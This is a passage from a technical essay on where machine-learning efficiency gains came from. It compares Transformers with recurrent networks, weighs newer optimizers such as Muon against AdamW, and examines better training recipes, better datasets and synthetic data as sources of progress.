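The two figures measure different things. The 61-fold saving reflects every difference between two translation systems. The 7.2-fold gain is an average over 103 Transformers and 127 other language models, including LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks and newer alternatives. The formula behind it also counts other improvements from the same period separately, by calendar year. Ho and colleagues found that a Transformer lowered the loss by 4.6% compared with another design of the same date, size and training data, then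 converted that reduction into an equivalent increase in compute.

Neither figure contradicts the 77-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM at one budget, and their estimate at small scale is close to 7.2-fold. The statistical estimate can't show whether the gain grows with scale, because its formula gives Transformers and other designs the same exponents.

### Evidence from other comparisons

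Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent, but some of them compared quite different things. Hestness and colleagues found no change in slope between LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, but both are recurrent designs, so the result is weak evidence about Transformers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues also found similar exponents across several arrangements of Transformers, including hybrids with LSTM parts. That evidence is more relevant, though the hybrids were still partly Transformers, and the study measured improvement with more data instead of more compute.

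The closest independent support for a tilt comes from models of speech rather than text. Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that Transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs in these models. For text, Ho and colleagues cite the 2020 study by Kaplan's group as evidence that the Transformer's advantage may be larger on long passages, such as those over 1,000 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, which may have led them to understate the gain.

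Both sets of results could fit Liu and Gore's argument that present language models have fixed exponents. They propose that loss falls with the cube root of training time because of the function that turns scores into probabilities. They also propose that loss falls in inverse proportion to width, because the network packs many features into the same numbers, and in inverse proportion to depth, because layers partly average out one another's errors. On this view, ordinary changes to a Transformer do not change the slopes, which fits the near-equal exponents of the older and newer Transformers, but a sufficiently different design could have different slopes. However, the theory is a proposal in a position paper and was not developed to explain LSTMs.

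### Recurrent networks with modern parts

If reading one token after another causes the flatter curve, improved recurrent networks should have it too. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose memory updates can run in parallel during training. They trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest budget was several hundred thousand times that of Gundlach and colleagues' biggest runs.

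The Transformer and xLSTM had almost the same slope. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, and with 220 it was 0.048 and 0.047. These exponents are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues partly because Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, so only the comparison between the two designs is informative. If the difference at 22 tokens per parameter is real, the Transformer's compute efficiency relative to xLSTM would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 for every thousandfold increase in compute.

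xLSTM also reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every budget tested. The likely reason is cost. The work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, but the work of updating a memory grows only in proportion to it. On passages of 8,192 tokens, the saving lets developers afford a larger xLSTM for the same compute. At equal size, the best models of both kinds had about the same loss. The advantage therefore depends on the length of the text and would be smaller on short passages.

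The researchers helped develop xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, so their results call for some caution. They compared xLSTM with a standard dense Transformer, not a mixture-of-experts model, and measured only the models' loss, not their performance on practical tasks. But favouring xLSTM would not easily explain the similar slopes, since a poorly tuned Transformer would probably have had a flatter curve, not a slightly steeper one.

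*ParaRNN* stays closer to the LSTM of 1997. Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, kept the non-linear memory update and found a way to calculate all the steps at once. Their program starts with an estimate of the network's state at every token, then repeatedly corrects all the estimates together. Each correction solves a simpler, linear chain by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, so a chain of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds. Three corrections were enough in all their experiments. The method performs extra operations, but it ran up to 665 times faster than processing the text one token at a time.

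With this method they trained an LSTM of 6.8 billion parameters and a Transformer of 6.9 billion. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the Transformer 9.55, a difference of about 0.04 in loss. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. Results on question-answering tests were mixed. The LSTM scored higher on a set of science questions (37.5% against 34.3%) but lower on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (57.7% against 61.5%).

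The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, extended to a model of this size, imply that a plain LSTM would need well over a thousand times the Transformer's compute to match it. The LSTM in *ParaRNN* didn't need that much extra compute, but it was not a plain LSTM. Danieli and colleagues replaced attention with it in a modern Transformer, kept the residual connections, normalization and additional layers, and added components from Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They also simplified the LSTM's memory so that each number in it depends directly on its own previous value but not on the others, and later layers mix them.

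This makes it doubtful that attention alone tilted the curve. Much of the difference may come from other parts of the Transformer, especially those that let a network grow deeper without becoming harder to train. Danieli and colleagues trained models of only four sizes and didn't fit exponents, so their result can't show which parts matter. To find out, researchers would have to add the modern parts to a plain LSTM one at a time and measure the slope after each addition.

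## How well do old designs do with modern optimizers and training recipes?

A network's results depend on both its design and its training recipe, which includes the optimizer, the number of passes through the data, the methods for varying the examples and the settings for all of these. New designs usually arrive with newer recipes, so when researchers compare them with an old design's published results, they can mistake gains from better training for gains from the design. They can check this by retraining the old design with the new recipe. If the old design then matches the new one, the recipe explains the gap. Better recipes are inventions too, so this moves credit from one kind of invention to another, except where the new recipe also uses more compute.

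### What an optimizer does with a gradient

For each weight, backpropagation gives a gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a weight with a gradient of 10 moves by 0.1, and one with a gradient of 0.1 moves by 0.001. A learning rate that is safe for the first weight barely moves the second.

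Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average:

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g

w ← w − η·m

Suppose the momentum coefficient β is 0.9. If the gradient stays at 1, its running average approaches 1, but if it alternates between 1 and −1, the average settles within about 0.05 of zero. The weight therefore moves steadily when the gradient keeps the same sign and moves little when the sign alternates. Most convolutional networks since AlexNet have used SGD, usually with momentum.

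Adam, from 2014, also keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides by its square root:

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The formulas leave out a correction for the first few steps. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also subtracts η·λ·w at each step. This weight decay keeps the weights from growing too large.

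Adam treats every weight separately. Muon, from 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix and changes the momentum matrix as a whole. Suppose that matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two patterns:

- a pattern with the rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), multiplied by 4
- a pattern with the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), multiplied by 2

Muon sets both multipliers to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This stops the strongest patterns from dominating the update. With steady gradients, Adam would turn every entry into 1, which is the first pattern alone. Muon approximates its result with a short series of matrix multiplications, without calculating the patterns explicitly. Developers usually still train some parts of the network with AdamW, including the first and last layers of a language model.

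### SGD can train a Transformer

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD with momentum came close to Adam in training a Transformer language model when batches were small, although earlier researchers had reported that such models were untrainable with SGD. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 passages, and tried several learning rates and momentum values for both optimizers. The gap between the optimizers was smallest with batches of 64 and widened as the batches grew.

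In another experiment, SGD finished ahead of Adam in training a model with a billion parameters on batches of 16 passages. The run took 850,000 steps and five days to process about 14 billion tokens.

When batches are small, Adam therefore has almost no advantage over SGD for the same number of FLOP, though in practice its advantage is large. At a fixed number of tokens, batches of 64 require 16 times as many steps as batches of 1,024, and each step has to wait for the one before. With Adam, larger batches make each step more productive, so developers can divide a batch among many chips and finish sooner. SGD gains much less from larger batches. Like the Transformer's parallel reading, Adam makes it practical to use more compute, a benefit that counting operations doesn't capture. The 1.67-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for AdamW over SGD may therefore not hold at other batch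 sizes.

### What equal tuning leaves of the claimed speedups

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten claims that newer optimizers train models faster than AdamW. Eight are for a twofold speedup, one is for 1.4-fold and one is for threefold.

Many comparisons between AdamW and newer optimizers ran AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, which is much too low for a model with 100 million parameters. Raising it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers were supposed to provide.

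Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. In one example, doubling AdamW's warm-up and halving its batch size lowered the loss by only 1%, from 3.298 to 3.263. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an exponent as low as 0.05 relating language models' loss to compute. At that exponent, lowering the loss by 1% is equivalent to saving about 20% of the compute.

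Wen's group measured each optimizer's speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data, then used the curve to find how much data AdamW would need to match that optimizer. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and the related method SOAP, all treat the weights as matrices.

To compare optimizers fairly, researchers need to tune the settings for each one separately. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer but about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. At shared settings, the new version appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52 compared with ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the factor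 was only 1.03.

Poor tuning also reversed the apparent trend. As the models grew eightfold, the change's advantage at shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a unit of loss), while its advantage after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The advantage was probably small and growing, but the growth is uncertain. It rests on three model sizes, the two larger sizes had one run per setting, and even the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token.

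### Does Muon's advantage shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues found that Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3- or 1.4-fold in their smallest models to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. From fitted curves, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. If this is right, Muon improves less with scale than AdamW does, and so helps least in the most expensive training runs.

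Qiu and colleagues dispute this. They found a steady speedup of about 1.4-fold for Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer on the smallest model, then scaled the learning rate and weight decay with model size, using rules they had derived for each optimizer. When they kept the settings the same for every model size, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup fell below 1.1-fold in the largest model.

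Qiu's group suspects that unsuitable settings explain the decline in other studies too. Wen's group predicted the settings for its largest models from smaller ones, and checked the AdamW prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. A less accurate prediction for Muon could have caused some of the decline. But the two groups also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

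Later evidence suggests that the proportion of compute Muon saves over AdamW stays roughly constant as training scales up. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a new variant of Muon. In its experiments, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach one target loss, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63.

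In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them used for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. This makes Wen's prediction for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic, but it doesn't give a speedup factor. The group chose Muon's learning rate to make its updates about the same size as AdamW's, instead of tuning the two optimizers separately. Qiu and colleagues consider matching update sizes the wrong way to adjust the learning rate as models grow. Despite its lower loss, the largest Muon model averaged lower than the AdamW model on mathematics tests (80.8% against 84.0%), though higher on coding tests (63.5% against 59.0%).

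Another large benchmark ranked the optimizers differently. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, two elaborations of AdamW, did best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, and at the larger sizes to tuning, because Semenov's group used lower learning rates. Semenov's results also show that short tests can overstate the advantage of new methods. In several settings, many optimizers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW caught up with some of them as training continued.

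Across these results, replacing AdamW with Muon gives a gain of about 1.1- to 1.6-fold. This is small compared with the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM, and similar to the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured for other single components.

### Old image networks with new recipes

Image recognition is a clearer test of training recipes because researchers have retrained the same residual networks for years. Published accuracies for ResNet-50 range from 75.2% to 79.5%, so the choice of baseline alone can change a new design's apparent lead by more than four points.

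Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, tried to find the best recipe for it. They kept the design essentially fixed and used no extra photographs. Their recipes blend pairs of training images, distort the images more strongly, lower the learning rate smoothly, and use a different loss function and optimizer. The last column below estimates compute from the number of passes and the number of pixels per image:

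| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes | Image width in training | Top-1 accuracy | Operations relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 | 75.3% | 1 |
| PyTorch software library | 90 | 224 | 76.1% | 1 |
| Recipe for DeiT, a vision transformer | 300 | 224 | 78.4% | 3.3 |
| Wightman and colleagues, short | 100 | 160 | 78.1% | 0.6 |
| Wightman and colleagues, medium | 300 | 224 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
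| Wightman and colleagues, long | 600 | 224 | 80.4% | 6.7 |

The short recipe raised accuracy by 2.8 points with a little over half the original compute. This gain came almost entirely from better training, though a slight design change, also present in the PyTorch version, may have contributed. The long recipe added another 2.3 points but took about 12 times as many operations as the short one. It ran for 110 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 15 for the short recipe.

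The effects of compute and recipe overlap here, as they did with dropout, because two of the techniques in the longer recipes slow learning at first and can hurt in a short run, but improve the final result. The gains are far too large to be explained by chance differences between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over 100 repetitions of the medium recipe.

*Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reported that residual networks with better training and scaling outperformed EfficientNets of every size tested. Wightman and colleagues cite an accuracy of 82.2% from that study for a 200-layer network with the original design. Their own 152-layer network reached 82.7% on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Residual networks were still competitive six years after their invention, and much of the apparent progress from newer designs had come from better training.

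### Convolution and vision transformers

By then vision transformers had begun to replace convolutional networks. Many researchers believed that convolutional networks worked well on small datasets but could not keep up with transformers on very large ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, states that vision transformers outperform residual networks "by a significant margin" when larger models train on larger datasets. On this view, transformers gain more from added scale than convolutional networks do.

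*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a purely convolutional network that could compete with a leading family of vision transformers. Researchers had studied most of its design choices separately over the previous decade but had not combined them. The network's performance is weaker evidence about old designs than the ResNet-50 experiments, because the design changed along with the training.

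A year later, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) directly tested the belief about very large datasets in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained a series of modern convolutional networks called NFNets on JFT-4B, a large collection of labelled images, with compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. The loss fell along a power law as compute increased. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute, and the best one reached 90.4% accuracy.

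Convolution did not fall clearly behind at the largest budgets, as it should have if the transformer improved much faster with compute on images. However, Smith and colleagues used published transformer results instead of retraining the transformers with equal care, so better tuning might have put the transformers ahead. The success of NFNets shows that reaching this level did not require abandoning convolution, but they are much newer than AlexNet or the original residual networks, and a convolutional network from 2012 might not have kept up.

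### Baselines that are too weak or too modern

Comparing a new design with an old one trained with poor settings exaggerates progress. A new network that reached 80% in 2021 would have beaten ResNet-50's original result by almost five points, but ResNet-50 itself could reach 80.4% with a good training recipe. The AdamW baselines with a low learning rate exaggerated progress in the same way.

Retraining an old design causes the opposite error when the aim is to measure all progress since it appeared. The 80.4% version of ResNet-50 benefits from six years of inventions in training, so using it as the 2015 baseline would leave those inventions out of the measured progress. The same error occurs on a smaller scale when a researcher reimplements an old network in current software, whose default settings may include later improvements. For example, the AlexNet in the Hernandez and Brown study had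 better initial weights than the original.

Giving both designs the same modern recipe solves only part of the problem, because a recipe can favour the design it was made for. ResNet-50 reached 78.4% accuracy with the DeiT recipe and 79.8% with Wightman's medium recipe, using the same image size and number of passes over the training data. Conversely, one vision transformer did worse with Wightman's long recipe than with the medium one, probably because it needed stronger measures against overfitting.

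A fair comparison of two designs or optimizers would therefore keep these things equal:

- **Data and test.** Both methods should learn from the same examples, and researchers should measure both in the same way.
- **Cost.** The comparison should specify whether this means data, operations or time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the measure was training time. In those small experiments, the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own calculations.
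- **Tuning effort.** Each method needs its own best settings, found with the same number of attempts. In the same study, a single randomly chosen setting cost Muon an expected 13.7% in performance and AdamW 7.5%, so a researcher with little time for tuning might reasonably prefer AdamW.
- **Stage of training.** Both runs should be complete. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls near the end.

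Researchers should repeat the comparison at several model sizes and batch sizes, retuning each time. In Xin's experiments, predicting the largest model's best settings from smaller models made the result worse by about 0.001 to 0.002 bits per byte, a substantial part of the difference under study. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) describes a search through more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to the batch size, none of which was best in both setups tested.

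Even a fair comparison of training loss may not predict which model is more useful. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough training data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks).

Researchers making a historical comparison also have to decide which later techniques the old design may use. To isolate the value of a new design, they should train each design with its best modern recipe. To measure all progress in methods since 2012, they should train the old network using only techniques from 2012, but tune those techniques well. The baseline should include a better learning rate, because anyone in 2012 could have found one by trying enough values. It should leave out blending pairs of training images, which was invented later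 and is part of the progress being measured.

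## How much of the improvement came from better data?

When researchers train an old and a new method on the same data, they leave out the effect of changes in the data over the years. A larger dataset counts as more compute here, because a method moves along its scaling curve only if its data grows with the model. A cleaner or better-chosen dataset of the same size lowers the error for the same compute, so it shifts the curve as a better algorithm would. Most statistical studies have no separate term for data quality, so they count such gains as algorithmic progress.

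### The photographs AlexNet needed

ImageNet appeared in 2009 with more than 3 million labelled images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the collections researchers had commonly used until then were about a hundred times smaller, with 37,000 images in LabelMe, 30,000 in PASCAL VOC and 9,000 in Caltech-101. Researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 images from each of Caltech-101's 101 categories.

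A network of AlexNet's size would have overfitted such a small collection. A label chosen from 101 categories supplies about 6.7 bits of information, so the labels for 30 photographs per category supply about 20,000 bits in total. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, which is about 3,000 per bit, compared with five per bit for ImageNet's labels.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network much like AlexNet, with ReLUs and dropout, on ImageNet for 12 days. They then retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101. It classified 86.5% of the test photographs correctly, better than any earlier system. The same design trained on Caltech-101 alone reached 46.5%. The first network also used far more compute, but training the second one for longer would probably have made it memorize its training set of about 3,000 photographs.

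ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs covering many everyday things, was released in 2009. Unless someone had labelled a comparable dataset earlier, learned systems could hardly have overtaken hand-built ones at recognizing such a range of things much before then, however fast computers had been. The first ImageNet contest took place in 2010, and AlexNet, a learned system, won the third in 2012.

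Learned systems needed more than a large number of pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes a 2008 collection of 80 million images from the internet, but they were only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked the labels. ImageNet's creators found candidate photographs through search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check them. Both steps relied on the web, so its growth partly determined when learned systems overtook hand-built ones.

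This limit applies only to broad image recognition. Neural networks won narrower contests, such as reading traffic signs, without ImageNet. The dataset alone also doesn't explain the result of the 2012 contest, since the runner-up, a hand-designed system, could train on the same photographs.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

One experiment on language models directly separates the effects of data and methods. Patel and Han (2026), writing for the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the network's design, optimizer and settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select the web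 pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the best model size for each. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the test score of the 2019 one:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years, at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
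| Newer dataset | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

The last figure follows from the yearly rate. Patel and Han emphasize that the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from models. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain and models for the other third.

Nearly all of the 12-fold gain must come from better text rather than more text. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP is enough to train on roughly 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so even the oldest dataset was large enough.

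The two gains overlap more than Patel and Han suggest when they call them mostly independent. If the gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 44 (3.7 times 12.0), about three times the actual gain from changing both. Their evidence for independence comes from test scores. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

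Such a formula can fit well even when the gains overlap a great deal. Suppose the old recipe scores 40 on old data and 46 on new data, while the new recipe scores 42 and 47. The new recipe adds two points on old data but only one on new data. A formula that adds a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data still explains 99% of the variation in scores, because most of that variation comes from the data.

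The choice of tests matters too. The models had learned from different texts, so Patel and Han could not compare them by their loss. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on the Pile did worse on these tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions. The order could well be different on a programming test.

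Patel and Han also warn that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale. Several newer components keep large training runs from breaking down or help with long texts, and these benefits hardly appear at 10^19 FLOP. They argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Better data may help large models less, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering can even hurt them, because it leaves so little text that it has to be repeated many times in training. Both effects would reduce better data's share of the improvement in the largest models.

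Other omissions favour methods. The experiment left out text written by paid experts or generated by other models, which developers now rely on heavily. It also gave every model the same tokenizer, so it did not measure any progress in tokenizers. It allowed only limited tuning, which makes the 3.7-fold gain less certain than its narrow error bars suggest.

### Better data in larger models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested datasets on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using the same training recipe for every dataset at a given scale. They measured accuracy on 22 language tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four possible answers:

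| Training data | Tokens (billions) | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 | 48.9 | 50.8% |
| Llama 2's private dataset | 2,000 | 49.2 | 45.8% |

A model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the group's own dataset, outperformed one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which is itself a selection of educational web pages. DCLM-Baseline's compute-equivalent gain over FineWeb-Edu is therefore more than two.

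It also came close to Llama 2 on the 22 tasks with a seventh of the compute, though it did worse on a wider set of 53 (31.8 against 34.1). The sevenfold saving is harder to interpret, because Meta trained Llama 2 with its own recipe and on nearly 300 tokens per parameter. Extra tokens add little that far beyond the balanced ratio of about 20, so a modest advantage in quality equals a large amount of compute.

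The larger runs used about a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's biggest ones, and the benefit of better data had not shrunk. When the training data doubled, DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu on the 22 tasks grew from 5.4 to 7.0 points. Ten ways of selecting data also ranked similarly in small and large models, with a correlation of 0.84 between the smallest models and those with 7 billion parameters. But two budgets are too few to establish a trend, and a stable ranking is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

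Most of the improvements came from fairly simple changes to how text was extracted and filtered. In smaller models, a better program for extracting text from web pages raised the score on the 22 tasks from 20.7 to 24.1. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs then selected the tenth of documents that most resembled a set of good examples. In models with 7 billion parameters, using instructions with answers and popular Reddit explanations as the examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia articles.

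People's judgements of quality were a poor guide to which documents would help. Good data here means data that raises scores on particular tests, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone were weaker at mathematics and programming. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains, because the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, after the group removed passages that overlapped with the test.

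### What is left after compute

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) proposed a similar experiment a year before Patel and Han's and predicted that most of the gains would come from the datasets. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese language model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to more data that matches the tests more closely. Llama 2 probably knows more about subjects that aren't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and presents no detailed evidence.

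The best reply comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain without counting any improvement in data quality. But that total measures loss on fixed collections of text, and choosing training pages that resemble exam questions may hardly improve the prediction of ordinary text. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one of the study's co-authors rejects the idea that data must explain the remaining gap, and says the study does not try to explain capabilities in general. The two positions are therefore compatible, since new methods may explain most of the progress measured by loss while better data explains most of the progress on tests.

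This doesn't settle how much data contributed at leading companies. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' answers still found very fast progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a sharp improvement in loss on the company's own code in 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term research and compute. That counts somewhat against Millidge, but "research" can include work on data, and training on more code would also lower the loss on code.

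In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion similar to Millidge's. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and data, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He puts data in a separate category, along with techniques for long texts and software that makes better use of particular chips.

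As a check, Byrnes uses Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on the 22 tasks from *DataComp-LM*. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimization and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, and says he has no experience training language models. Still, his estimates of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are fairly close to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured.

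The main objection to Byrnes's estimate is that it relied on a study of only a few inventions. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the study had not tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to nearly 10x. The same reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain its lead.

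More direct evidence comes from a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, always on the same dataset. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that the contestants' methods improved about 1.6-fold a year, with model size also fixed. This is faster than Byrnes's 30% a year and Patel and Han's 24%, so better methods can bring substantial gains without better data. But the contestants were optimizing one small model for one target, and some of their tricks may not help elsewhere.

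### Data made by earlier models

Synthetic data, which a model generates, belongs partly under algorithmic progress and partly under compute, because generating examples takes compute. AlphaGo Zero, for example, made all its own training games, and few people would call its success an improvement in data.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes reinforcement learning in language models as a way to make data. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model then learns from the correct attempts. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it writes about a million tokens to find one correct solution. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so finding the solution takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it once. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts needs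 a tenth as much compute to find a solution, so training a better model also reduces the compute needed to make later data.

Distilling a larger model into a smaller one also transfers the benefit of earlier compute. Ho's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, but the two together used 103. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the larger model, and the saving grows if many smaller models learn from the same one. The example doesn't show that someone starting from nothing could have reached DistilBERT's level with 3 units. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the news site Transformer, smaller companies can multiply their effective compute severalfold by training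 on the outputs of larger models.

Filtering with a model can also take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tested a filter that used a 154-million-parameter language model. Running it over their whole collection of 240 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about two-thirds of the compute for their largest training run. But the simple word classifier chose better data with a tiny fraction of that compute. Finding the best filter still took compute, because the group had to train models on the competing datasets, and they report 416 such experiments.

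Some of the most valuable data still comes from people. *The sample efficiency black hole* reports that for each skill, developers need hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading rules, and that the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. Like the ImageNet labels, this data would not have come from a faster chip or a better network.

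## Would the inventions have come without growing compute?

Growing compute may have caused some of the inventions, in which case credit cannot be divided as if each could have grown without the other. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments and try more ideas. They can also see which ideas work at large scale, since small tests can mislead. More compute may also change what they look for, because researchers who expect ten times the budget next year want methods that can use it.

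### When the ideas appeared and when they spread

If nobody could have thought of these methods without modern computers, their first publications should be recent. The years of wide use below are approximate:

| Idea | First publication | Wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963 | late 1980s | about 25 years |
| Rectified units (ReLUs) | 1969 | about 2014 | 45 years |
| Convolution | 1979 | about 2014 | 35 years |
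| LSTM | 1997 | about 2015 | 18 years |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | about 2018 | 4 years |
| Residual connections | 2015 | about 2017 | 2 years |

Even the dates of first publication are open to dispute. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, while *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) places its development between 1960 and 1981 and dates the LSTM to 1995. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) reports that almost everyone in computer vision was using convolution within two years of AlexNet. ReLUs spread with the same networks.

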